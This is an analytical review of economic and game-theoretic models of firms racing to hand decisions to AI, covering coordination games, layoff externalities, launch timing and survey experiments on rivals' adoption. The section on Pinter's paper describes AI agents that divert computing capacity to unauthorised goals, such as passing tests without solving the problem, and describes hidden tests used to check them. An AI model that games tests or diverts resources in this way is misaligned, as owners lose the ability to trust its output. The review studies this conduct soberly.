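The last row of the table shows the Red Queen race in its simplest form. The AI answers customers faster than people can, but costs 2 more a year than it saves. A firm that adopts it alone takes business worth 10 from its rival and earns 108, while the rival drops to 90. The rival then adopts it too and wins the business back. Each firm then has the customers it started with but pays 2 more a year to keep them.

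Dasdan's model of firms that compete by expanding output works in much the same way. Total revenue in the market is fixed, and each firm's share of it equals its share of total output. If two equal firms divide revenue of 600 and one doubles its output, its revenue rises to 400 and its rival's falls to 200. If both double their output, each earns 300 again but has higher running costs.

However, firms aren't necessarily worse off when their gains cancel out. With no common loss, P − R is v, the net saving from automation. If v were 5, the firms would compete for the same customers, end up with the same shares as before and each still keep the 5. The race harms them only if the AI costs more than it saves, or if it damages the trade as a whole by more than the net saving.

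One test is therefore whether a company that owned both firms and ran them as separate brands would automate their decisions. Business that moved from one brand to the other would add nothing to its profit, and it would bear all of the common loss. Automating both brands would change its total profit by 2v − 4e, so it would do this only if v were greater than 2e. Its profit would rise from 200 to 206 in the mutual-gain example, but fall to 180 in the prisoner's dilemma, 172 in the stag hunt and in chicken, and 196 in the pure Red Queen case. Automating only one brand would not raise its profit in those last four cases either.

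If a single owner of all the firms would hand over control, competition isn't needed to explain why separate firms do, though it may make them do it sooner. If a single owner would refuse, competition is driving the choice, and the firms are in a stag hunt if each would keep control when sure that its rivals would too.

A chain of shops with competitors in some towns and none in others comes close to a real version of the test. If it automates pricing only where it has competitors, rivalry is the likely reason. If it automates pricing everywhere, the reason may be v, although software bought for one town costs little to extend to the next. Invoice approval is a clearer case because customers never see it, so g, d and e are probably all close to zero, and a firm that automates it is responding to v alone. Much office automation may be of this kind.

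A single owner would consider only its own profits, so its refusal to automate doesn't mean that automation is bad for society. Suppose the AI saves each firm 8, and each firm's lower costs push prices down enough to cost every firm 5. With g and d at 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms end up with 98, as in the pure Red Queen case. But here lower prices have moved 10 from each firm to its customers, whereas in the Red Queen case each firm spent the missing 2 on running the AI and paying for its mistakes. A single owner would refuse to automate in both cases, but in this example its refusal would leave customers worse off. Askell and colleagues similarly point out that price wars are a collective problem for the companies involved but mostly good for consumers.

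### What makes lagging cost more than leading gains

The lead gain g and the lag loss d both arise when one firm has handed over and the other has not. If customers only move between the two firms and are worth as much to either, the leader gains what the laggard loses, so g equals d. Dasdan's fixed revenue works this way, and it is a reasonable starting point for two supermarkets that draw on the same town. For d to exceed g, some of the laggard's lost profit must go to someone other than the leader or disappear.

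One possible cause is that human decision-making needs a minimum scale. Suppose two insurers share the cost of a school that trains people to assess claims, and each pays 9. If one of them hands claims over to AI and withdraws, the other must pay the full 18. It may also lose business worth 3 to its faster rival. The leader has gained 3 from its lead and the laggard has lost 12, which are the figures in the stag hunt example. (The 9 that the leader no longer pays belongs in v, because it would save that amount whatever its rival did.)

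The laggard may also deal with customers or suppliers that have automated. If wholesale buyers use software that requires a quote within seconds, a supplier that takes an hour loses the order to an automated competitor. But the buyers' software can also compare every supplier's price, so the competitor earns a thinner margin on the order than the laggard used to, and most of the lost profit goes to the buyers.

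Liability can work in the same direction. Courts often treat the usual practice of a trade as evidence of reasonable care. While human review is the usual practice, a firm that automates its decisions alone takes a legal risk that would fade if everyone did the same, which reduces g. As automated checks become the norm, a firm that still relies on people may have to defend that choice after an accident, which increases d. The rival does not gain what the firm loses in either case.

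Customers' preferences are harder to classify. Some people want a person to answer for decisions about their loans or insurance, at least until automated decisions become normal. If they borrow less from the first lender to automate, its lead gain shrinks and its rival gains nothing. Their reluctance disappears once both lenders have automated, so the result can be a stag hunt. But if they move to the lender that still has people make the decisions, that lender's lag loss (d) falls by as much as the leader's gain (g), and the stag hunt doesn't appear.

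For g to exceed d, the leader needs a source of profit that it doesn't take from its rival and that vanishes when both have it. For example, a used-car dealer might have software that spots underpriced cars at auction. The dealer earns 12 from them, while a rival that relies on human buyers loses only 3, because it seldom found those cars before. If both dealers run the software, they bid against each other until the bargains are gone, and the extra money goes to the sellers of the cars. This is the chicken example, and the rival does better to keep relying on its human buyers.

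A firm that can copy its competitor's system in a month loses little by lagging. Askell and colleagues, writing about companies that develop AI, point out that late entrants can learn from the leader's research, know more about demand and face clearer regulation. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. The loss from lagging should be larger where the leader can secure customers, data or skilled staff before others can follow.

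People may also fear falling behind more than the payoffs justify. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose the fast, unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. Falling behind tended to have the same effect, but participants' general attitude to risk predicted little. The researchers found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the effects they had set out to test failed to appear.

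### How sure a firm must be of its rivals

In a stag hunt, a firm has to decide on the basis of what it expects its rival to do. Let b be the probability it gives to the rival keeping control. With the numbers in the example, keeping control earns 100b + 82(1 − b) on average, and handing over earns 95b + 86(1 − b). Keeping control is at least as good when

5b ≥ 4(1 − b),

which means b ≥ 4/9. A firm will keep people in charge only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will. The 5 is what it throws away by automating when its rival hasn't, and the 4 is what it loses by holding out when its rival has automated. In general the threshold is (v + d − e)/(d − g), so it rises as the AI gets cheaper or more accurate.

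*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) gives the definition of risk dominance that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. An outcome is risk-dominant if each player's part in it is the best choice whenever the other player is at least 50% likely to play theirs. Keeping control meets this definition in the example because the threshold is below one half. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games of this size, players who observe the payoffs with a very small error end up at the risk-dominant outcome, even if another outcome would give both a higher payoff.

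A modest change in the lag loss can therefore decide the outcome. If d rises from 12 to 14, the threshold becomes 6/11, or about 55%. Each firm still earns 100 if both keep control, against 86 if both hand over. But handing over is now risk-dominant, and two firms that are slightly unsure of the payoffs would both hand over and earn 86.

Trust becomes harder to sustain in a larger market. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and a single automated rival is enough to cause the full lag loss. A firm then keeps control only if it believes there is at least a 4/9 chance that all its rivals will too. If each rival independently keeps control with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them do is about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) with ten rivals and 0.36 with twenty. It falls below 4/9 at sixteen rivals. To keep control, a firm with twenty rivals would have to be about 96% sure that each one will, and a firm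 with a hundred rivals more than 99% sure.

The result is worse than the arithmetic suggests, because every firm can do the same calculation. If twenty-one firms each think the others are 95% reliable, each will hand over its decisions, and none will have been reliable. This can happen without any firm being greedy or changing its mind about what would be best for everyone. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which the cooperative choice pays only if every player makes it. As the number of players grows, the range of payoffs for which cooperation is risk-dominant shrinks to nothing. Smaller groups also do better in the model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020).

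However, one automated rival among twenty may do little harm. If the lag loss, like the other effects of rivals' automation, grows in proportion to the share of rivals that have handed over control, only the expected share matters. A firm that expects 95% of its rivals to keep control will then keep it too, however many rivals it has. The firms' choices may also be correlated. If all twenty take advice from the same consultants, they will probably make the same choice, and the chance that they all keep control could be close to 0.95.

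Having more competitors can make it safer for a firm to keep humans in control. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, study stag hunts in which cooperation pays once enough people choose it, and find that larger groups make participants more willing to cooperate. Suppose suppliers will keep employing human negotiators as long as at least three of a firm's rivals do. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least three do is 12.5% with three rivals and about 95% with ten. A crowded market therefore helps human-run firms if they need only a few competitors to keep humans in control, but hurts them if they need every competitor to do so.

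### When the harm falls only on outsiders

In the mutual-gain example, both firms earn 103 and neither faces a dilemma. Game theorists call this order of payoffs deadlock. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) describes it as a game in which defection, here handing over decisions, "also yields the socially preferred outcome", but that is true only if society consists of the two players.

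Suppose each handover also imposes a loss of 5 on outsiders. They might be loan applicants whom the software wrongly rejects or, in an example from Askell and colleagues, people awaiting trial whom a biased program scores as dangerous. A court buys that program, and the accused have no say in the purchase. If both firms automate, they gain 6 between them, outsiders lose 10, and society is worse off by 4. A single owner of both firms would still automate, because the owner would gain the 6 and outsiders would bear the loss.

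A firm's net private return may be higher because others bear some of the harm it causes. If each firm in the example had to bear its own 5 of harm, v would fall from 15 to 10. Both would still hand over, because each would earn 109 instead of 100 if the other did not, and 98 instead of 89 if the other did. But both would end up with 98, less than the 100 they started with, so the game would change from mutual gain to a prisoner's dilemma.

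The payoffs also affect whether firms have reason to support rules. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a rule that bound every firm would raise all their profits, so we would expect at least some of them to ask for it. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies guard against the misuse of facial recognition. Such a request is weak evidence of a dilemma, because a large firm may also want rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Where the firms gain and only outsiders lose, the firms have no profit motive to ask for a rule. The people harmed have to demand one, which they can do only if they know that an automated decision was the cause.

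## Economic models of the automation race

The two-firm model above accepts any payoffs. Several 2026 papers instead derive the payoffs from wages, sales and risks. They reach different conclusions about whether the players have a dominant strategy, mainly because they make different assumptions about how one player's choice affects the others.

### Firms that lay off one another's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap*, which Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas first released in March 2026, starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but the laid-off workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms.

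In the model, N identical firms each choose the share α of their tasks to automate. Three quantities, measured in units of the wage for one task, determine what they choose:

- The cost saving, s, is the wage minus what the AI costs.
- The demand loss, l, is what the whole industry loses in sales for each automated task.
- The friction, k, measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on to less suitable tasks. When a firm has automated a share α, the next task costs kα to convert.

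Suppose the AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, losing 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so l is 0.35. Let k be 1.

The firms all sell at the same price and divide the industry's revenue equally, so each one bears only 1/N of the sales that its own layoffs destroy. With seven firms, that is 0.05 per task. A firm's gain from automating one more task is therefore

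s − l/N − kα,

and it keeps automating until this reaches zero, at

α = (s − l/N)/k = 0.65.

If the seven firms chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole demand loss, and would stop at

α = (s − l)/k = 0.35.

In this example, each firm gains 6.1% of its original wage bill compared with no automation if all firms stop at 35%, but only 1.6% if they all go to 65%. Competition therefore eliminates about three quarters of the gain. Workers' total income, including what laid-off workers recover, falls to 76% of its original level at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one.

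If the firms can choose only between these two rates, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that goes to 65% while the other six stay at 35% gains 10.6%, and one that stays at 35% while the others go to 65% loses 2.9%. Going to 65% raises a firm's profit by 4.5 points in either case, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whichever rate it chooses. The lead gain and the lag loss are both zero, so the model rules out a stag hunt by assumption. The firms are racing only in a loose sense, since none of them responds to what the others do.

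More competition leads to more automation. A monopolist would bear the whole demand loss and automate 35% of tasks. Two firms would automate 52.5%, and a very large number would approach 70%, twice the rate that is best for them. If AI were only slightly cheaper than people (s = 0.1), three firms would automate nothing because each would bear 0.117 of the loss per task, more than s. With a fourth firm, each would bear 0.088, and all four would automate.

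Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the case without friction, where every task is equally easy to automate. Each firm then automates everything if s is greater than l/N, and all of them lose by it if s is less than l. Suppose there are seven firms and AI saves only 0.2 per task. Because this saving exceeds each firm's 0.05 share of the lost sales, every firm replaces its whole workforce and ends up 0.15 per task worse off than if none had. When s is 0.7, full automation without friction raises every firm's profit. The dilemma among the firms is therefore worst when AI is only a little cheaper than people.

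As AI becomes easier to install, the dilemma can turn into mutual gain for the firms. If k falls from 1 to 0.3 in the original example, the competitive rate and the best joint rate both reach 100%. The firms' former workers, however, lose most of their pay.

### Why more productive AI widens the gap

In the example so far, AI does the same work as a person for less money. If it also produces more per task, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and takes a larger share of the industry's revenue, which gives it another reason to automate. As in Dasdan's model, the gains in market share cancel out once every firm has automated equally.

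When automated tasks yield more output, the price falls but the industry's total revenue doesn't grow, because it depends on how much customers have to spend. The automation rate that is best for the firms jointly therefore stays the same, while the competitive rate rises. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect. If an automated task yields 10% more output and sales are worth about one wage per task, the competitive rate rises from 65% to about 73%, while the joint optimum stays at 35%.

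They note that their calculation, which is in money, understates what people can consume, because lower prices let each dollar buy more. They find that better AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would maximise the firms' joint profit, but they don't claim that it makes society worse off overall. As in Baumol's account of innovation, customers can gain from a race that leaves no firm ahead of the others.

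### When the lost demand comes back

The argument depends on laid-off workers earning less than before. If they find better-paid work, automation creates demand, and each firm receives only a seventh of the benefit. If they earn 30% more than in their old jobs, for example, l becomes −0.15, the competitive rate is 72% and the best joint rate is 85%, so firms automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, but they consider this less likely in the short run because studies of laid-off workers have found large and lasting losses of earnings.

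Falling wages don't solve the problem either. They reduce the saving from automation, but the gap closes only if wages fall to the cost of the AI.

A more serious objection is that falling interest rates could restore the lost demand. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In a frictionless economy, interest rates would then fall until other people borrowed and spent the extra savings. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in this case there would be no reason to correct the firms' choices. They argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already close to zero and can't fall enough, or when laid-off workers can't borrow against their future pay. The harm therefore depends on the state of the whole economy, which their model of a single industry leaves out.

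The model also predicts falling profits across a fragmented industry during mass layoffs. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so such a fall would be evidence for the trap. Falk and Tsoukalas say that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to be visible.

### What would close the gap

Falk and Tsoukalas judge six remedies by whether they change a firm's gain from automating one more task. Applied to the seven-firm example, their formulas give these rates:

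| Remedy | Version in the example | Rate firms choose | Best joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | Any amount | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Worker shareholding | Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Agreement among firms | Four of the seven take part | 50% for members, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Retraining | Laid-off workers recover 65% of lost pay | 67.5% | 52.5% |
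| Automation tax | 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes how much firms automate. A basic income adds the same amount to customers' spending however much a firm automates, and a profit tax takes the same fraction of every dollar, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same. Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best, but mainly by making automation less harmful. Firms automate slightly more than they did before.

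The automation tax charges each firm for the six sevenths of the demand loss that would otherwise fall on its rivals. If AI also raises output per task, the tax has to be higher to offset firms' pursuit of market share. The government would need to measure how much each firm has automated, and a country that taxed automation when others did not might drive it abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas would drop the tax once full automation maximized the firms' combined profits. The remaining problem would be how to share the income, and they would then tax profits to fund a basic income.

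### Putting lost oversight in place of lost demand

The harm in this model is lost consumer demand. The model does not include loss of human control, and in it, automating a task means laying off the person who did the work. But a firm can lay off typists without handing any decisions to AI, or let AI set its prices and keep its whole staff.

The formulas could still describe lost oversight if its costs fell on firms in the same way as those of lost demand, but that depends on the kind of cost. A firm pays for many of its own errors, and those costs only reduce its saving, s. A scandal that makes customers distrust a whole trade works much like lost demand, because each firm bears only a fraction of the damage it causes. Harm to rejected loan applicants may never reduce the lenders' profits.

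Suppose that lost oversight costs a total of 0.35 per automated task, the same as the demand loss, but the seven firms bear only a fifth of this cost. The firms then automate 69% of their tasks if they compete and 63% if they maximise their joint profit. Counting everyone's losses, the best rate is still 35%. An agreement among the firms would therefore do very little to reduce the excess automation. Most of the excess arises because the firms ignore harm to outsiders, so for the firms this case is closer to mutual gain than to a prisoner's dilemma.

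Lost oversight could also make it more expensive for other firms to keep people in charge, for instance because fewer colleges train claims assessors. Lost demand has no such effect in the model, and adding it can change the game. Let the cost of keeping a person on each task rise by x times the average share a that rivals have automated. A firm's gain from automating one more task becomes

s − l/N − kα + xa.

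Suppose the AI costs slightly more than it saves, so that s is −0.05, and let x be 1.5, with the other numbers as before. If no rival has automated anything, a firm loses from the start by automating, so it keeps its people. If every rival has automated everything, the firm does best to do the same. When all firms automate at the same rate, each wants to automate less than the others if that rate is below 20%, and more if it is above 20%. The industry can therefore settle at either no automation or full automation, and every firm earns more if nobody automates.

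Adding one term turns a game with a dominant strategy into a stag hunt. Both extremes are stable only if the effect is strong enough that x is greater than k, which here means that keeping a person costs two and a half times as much once all rivals have automated.

### When to release a risky product

The timing of a launch can produce either kind of game from the same assumptions. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two AI developers that can each release a product now or test it first and release it next period. These firms sell AI, but a bank deciding when to let AI approve loans faces a similar choice if early adopters keep the customers they win.

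Suppose a safe product earns a developer 100 per period if it has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 100 in liability, and the chance that the product is unsafe is 55%. Releasing it untested then has an expected loss of 10 (45 − 55). If a period of testing would reveal any danger, both firms would do best to wait, since they would learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn from a test.

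However, a firm that releases first with a safe product keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Its gain from going early is the chance that both products are safe, multiplied by the extra market share. Choi and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how this gain compares with the expected loss:

- If the gain is above 10, releasing early is a dominant strategy.
- If it is between 5 and 10, each firm releases early only if it expects its rival to.
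- If it is below 5, waiting is a dominant strategy.

The threshold of 5 arises because two firms that both release early split the market and the expected loss. A firm risks losing 10 if it releases early alone, but only 5 if its rival also releases early. Early releases are therefore strategic complements. If both firms release early, each ends up 5 worse off than if both had waited.

If the first mover keeps 70% of the market and the two products' risks are unrelated, both products are safe about 20% of the time, the gain is about 4, and both firms wait. If the products share underlying technology, so that either both are safe or neither is, the chance that both are safe rises to 45%. The gain is then 9, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the products share technology and the first mover keeps 80% of the market instead of 70%, the gain is 13.5 and both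 firms release early whatever they expect. Developers that build on the same technology are therefore more likely to race, even though each product is as safe as before.

Poor testing can have the opposite effect. If a test misses many dangers and the two products carry the same risk, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's launch than by testing its own product. Sometimes only one firm releases early, as in the game of chicken. At other times neither does, although both would profit from the information gained from a release. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In the general version of their model, low risk tends to lead to a race, higher risk to too few early releases, and very high risk to no early release whether the firms compete or cooperate.

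Firms that adopt AI could wait and watch in the same way, but only if they can see a rival's failures. A retailer can see a competitor's prices without knowing whether those prices are losing it money. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and cause no further harm. A company that has dismissed the people who used to make its decisions can't go back so easily. Waiting is therefore worth more to it than in the model.

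These payoffs exclude any harm beyond a developer's liability. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist acts in society's interest if the share of the total harm it is liable for equals the share of the total benefit it earns as profit. Two competing firms may still release too early under that rule, because each also wants to be first.

### Users who stop checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game to individual AI users rather than firms. Each user can check the AI's work when it matters, or accept it unchecked and get more done.

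Hila assumes that isolated users face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves effort by skipping checks, whatever the others do, but everyone suffers when unreliable work spreads. Members of small groups, such as a school project team or a start-up, instead choose whether to disclose their use of AI and document their sources. Each does best by matching the others, and all prefer that everyone do both.

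These payoffs are assumptions. Hila does not derive them from the cost of checking or the damage done by errors, so the paper can't tell us which game real users face. Its account of how careful users give in is more informative. If n people delegate, Hila writes the benefit to each of them as

P(n)/C + rn.

Here P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the advantage of working the same way as other people. Quality eventually falls as n grows, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. Delegation can still be attractive because rn keeps rising. Careful users also delegate, because they would be at a disadvantage once most others had done so.

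This describes a stag hunt at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why someone would follow the majority, but in a prisoner's dilemma people would also stop checking when everyone else still checks. Saving effort might be reason enough to stop, but that depends on how much undetected errors harm the user, which Hila does not estimate.

Hila expects discussion to help small groups, because people who have argued about proper use feel bound by what they agreed. In larger populations, institutions would have to set rules and penalties that change the payoffs. The small-group result should not be applied to competing companies. Members of a project team share one product, so each suffers if a colleague's part is unreliable, whereas a shop may gain customers from a rival's mistakes. The coordination game therefore fits departments of one company better than companies in the same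 market.

### After the handover

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies what happens once AI is in charge of part of a firm's production. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, but the paper gives the author's own views.

Each firm in the model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the firm's business and diverts the rest to a task that nobody authorised. For example, an agent meant to write software might use its capacity to pass performance tests without solving the real problem. The agent's objective gives weight to both the firm's profit and the agent's score on the diverted task, and the owner can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

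The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its objective in either use:

m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful AI) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

In this formula, b is the amount diverted and ψ is the weight on the score. The constant b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops being rewarding. The firm can expect to keep a fraction m of its profit after allowing for the risk of a disaster that affects every firm.

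Falling wages limit how much capacity agents divert from useful work. When agents across the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to return capacity to useful work.

The common risk has the opposite effect: diversion by some agents encourages diversion by others. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster becomes. Because a disaster destroys profits but leaves the agents' scores untouched, a higher risk makes useful work less valuable to each agent relative to diversion. This effect would vanish if a disaster reduced scores by the same proportion as profits.

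In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the two forces allow three outcomes, with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The 3% and 87% outcomes are stable because small errors in what agents expect of one another die out, while at 35% they grow. The chance of a disaster is about 14% at the low outcome and 99% at the high one. The example is extreme because the disaster destroys 99% of output. If the risk were about 40% less sensitive to diversion and the other numbers stayed the same, the example would meet Pinter's sufficient condition for a single outcome.

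A small change in the agents' objective can also greatly increase diversion. In the same example, the agents divert nothing if the weight on the score, ψ, is below about 0.017. Between 0.017 and 0.027, low and high diversion are both possible, and above 0.027 only high diversion is. An owner who saw little diversion at 0.026 would have no warning that raising ψ slightly, to just above 0.027, would lead to high diversion.

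Pinter's result on verification is the one most closely related to human oversight. Suppose owners can pay for hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the work. If one firm buys more tests, its agent diverts less from useful work. But if every firm does, production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. More verification doesn't always make people better off if firms keep the same amount of AI. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does make them better off, because it reduces diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful output.

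In Pinter's one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in AI investment raises welfare, because each firm ignores how its own investment affects wages and the common risk. Adding a second sector can reverse this result. Suppose the economy combines software with electronic devices, and the software agents divert far more capacity than the device agents. More AI in the device sector increases the output of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then return some of their capacity to useful work.

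In the main example, where the agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other, expanding the second sector lowers total diversion and raises welfare. A tax on AI capacity helps in the first sector but does harm in the second. Pinter repeated the calculation for 27 combinations of the agents' rewards, and expanding the second sector raised welfare in 25. The reversal disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other, because the price of software then rises too little.

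The evidence for the size of these effects is weak. Pinter obtained the parameter values by asking four language models, three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. The values, including how often AI agents misuse computing capacity, are therefore opinions rather than measurements, and Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory. The language models' central answers imply a single outcome with little diversion, and the common risk adds almost nothing to it, but their pessimistic answers allow for much larger losses. Pinter's model is more useful for showing which quantities to measure.

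### The assumption that decides the game

The models have different players, but in each one the kind of game depends on whether one player's choice changes what another gains by making the same choice.

| Model | Players and their choice | Effect of others' choices on a player's own gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Firms choose how much to automate | None in the basic version | Dominant strategy |
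| Choi and colleagues | Developers choose when to release | A rival's early release halves the expected loss from going early, but may also reveal the danger for free | Dominant strategy, two outcomes, or one early firm |
| Hila | Users choose whether to check | Set by assumption | Prisoner's dilemma for isolated users, coordination game in small groups |
| Pinter | AI agents choose how much capacity to divert | Lower wages make useful work pay more, and the common risk makes it pay less | One outcome or several |

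Only *The AI Layoff Trap* models ordinary firms choosing how far to automate. It finds a dominant strategy because it assumes that rivals' layoffs cost a firm the same amount however much it automates. It would therefore be circular to cite the model as evidence that real firms would automate even if their competitors held back. Testing that claim would require measuring what a firm gains by automating while its rivals still keep people in charge.

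## Whether early adopters gain and rivals follow

Outsiders can't see a firm's payoffs, but they can see some of its behaviour, and the four games predict different behaviour.

| Game | Hands over even if sure its rivals won't | Effect of expecting more rivals to hand over | Backs a binding rule to keep control | Keeps a non-binding promise to keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | None | Yes | No |
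| Stag hunt | No | More likely to hand over | Yes | Yes, if it trusts its rivals |
| Chicken | Yes | Less likely to hand over | Only if it expects to be left behind | No |
| Mutual gain | Yes | None | No | No |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would vote for a law against automating even though it would break a mere promise not to automate. In a game of chicken, the two firms disagree about the law. With the numbers used earlier, the law would lower the payoff of the firm that expects to automate alone by 4 and raise its rival's by 9.

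In real markets, the net private return, v, differs from firm to firm. Some firms may automate decisions regardless of what their rivals do, while others wait to see. Firms also choose how much to automate, and one that would automate anyway may automate more under pressure from rivals.

The prediction that early adopters gain is hard to test because no firm can be certain that its rivals will hold back. Whether rivals follow is easier to test, because researchers can change what firms expect.

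### Telling firms what their rivals do

Adoption figures alone can't show whether firms are responding to one another. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an experiment inside the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms. About 3,000 firms guessed what share of companies in their sector and size class were using AI or robots. The researchers then told a random half the real share, which they had calculated from the previous year's survey. Every firm then said what share it expected by 2027 and whether it planned to use each technology itself.

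Among firms that didn't receive the figures, 93% underestimated adoption by their rivals, and the average error was 24.6 percentage points. Receiving the figures raised the share of rivals that firms expected to adopt by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%.

Dividing 6.7 by 8.1, the rise in expectations, gives about 0.83, a rough measure of how strongly firms respond to one another. Cullen and colleagues' estimate also accounts for how wrong each firm had been. They find that a firm's chance of adopting robots rises by 0.704 percentage points for each extra percentage point of rivals it expects to adopt. Robots therefore look like strategic complements.

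But a slope of 0.704 is too shallow to produce two stable outcomes. In the version of the layoff model with rising costs of keeping people, the industry can settle at either extreme only if the equivalent slope, x/k, is above 1. Below 1, each round of responses is smaller than the one before, so the chain reaction eventually stops. A subsidy that directly raised robot use by 1 point would raise it by about 3.4 points in total (1 + 0.704 + 0.704² + ...). This calculation is only a rough guide, because firms were guessing about AI and robots together, and the slope may be steeper than average at some levels of adoption.

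For AI, Cullen and colleagues found no significant effect. Plans to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but the estimates are imprecise enough that increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points, respectively, remain plausible. The researchers suggest that many firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and that firms respond more cautiously to a technology their rivals are mostly still trying out. A stag hunt could also produce this result if 27% of rivals is still too few to make most firms follow.

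The firms that received no information expected, on average, only 19.3% of their rivals to use AI or robots by 2027, yet 48% planned to use predictive AI themselves and 52% planned to use generative AI. With an average that low, at most 39% of firms can have expected half or more of their rivals to adopt. So at least 13% of firms planned to use generative AI while expecting most of their rivals to use neither AI nor robots, and the true figure is probably much higher. Those firms don't seem to be playing a stag hunt, in which they would adopt only because they expected everyone else to.

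However, using AI is a much smaller step than letting it make a decision. Most of the Italian firms that used AI did so experimentally or to a limited extent. A firm might try a chatbot regardless of what its rivals do, but still refuse to let AI set its prices until they let AI set theirs.

Firms may also not adopt AI as planned, though their plans have become a better guide to actual use. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and about 21% did.

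### Fear of falling behind, or a lesson about the technology

Suppose a furniture maker hears that half its rivals cut wood with robots. It may fear losing orders to them, which is the competition channel. It may also conclude that the robots work well, which is the learning channel. In the two-firm model, competition makes the firm give more weight to the lag loss, d, while learning raises its estimate of v. A furniture maker with no rivals could still learn from factories in another country that the robots work well.

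The difference matters because learning could make adoption spread from firm to firm even when they all gain from it. Firms would then be copying a good idea rather than reluctantly giving up human control. A positive slope therefore doesn't by itself show that firms are in a stag hunt.

Cullen and colleagues couldn't separate the two channels, because the same news affects both. They looked at markets where a few firms make most of the sales, since competition should matter less there. The response was somewhat larger in those markets and among firms with high profit margins, but the differences could be due to chance. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* nevertheless presents fear of falling behind as a strong motive. It also reports the clearest response among firms with high margins, which competitors usually threaten least.

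Baumann, Cullen and colleagues did find an effect for AI in a follow-up, *Innovation without borders?*. They surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries in late 2025 and told half of them what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. These firms then planned to spend 10.1% of their investment budget on AI over the next year, compared with 8.3% among the rest. When the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI rose by 10 percentage points, the firm planned to raise AI's share of its own budget by 5.7 points.

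The two studies agree better than they seem to. The Italian survey asked whether a firm would use AI, and the European one asked how much it would spend. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms would spend anything at all, they found no significant effect either. News about rivals seems to make firms spend more on a technology that most of them would have bought anyway. In the group that received no information, 78% expected to spend something on AI, although the average firm in the survey believed that only about one in seven similar domestic firms had invested in it. (The average error is uncertain. The main text of the paper puts it at 14 points and its summary at more than 20, while Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) gives about 18 for what appears to be the same survey.)

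Expecting more German, French and Italian companies to invest in AI had no significant effect on a firm's own plans. If firms were only learning from others whether AI works, similar companies abroad would presumably influence them too. This points towards competition, but firms may also doubt that a method that works in Germany will suit a Greek company.

The response to domestic rivals was also about twice as strong in markets with many competitors as in markets dominated by a few. This is again consistent with competition as the explanation, though the estimate for markets with many competitors is statistically weak and the Italian results tended in the opposite direction.

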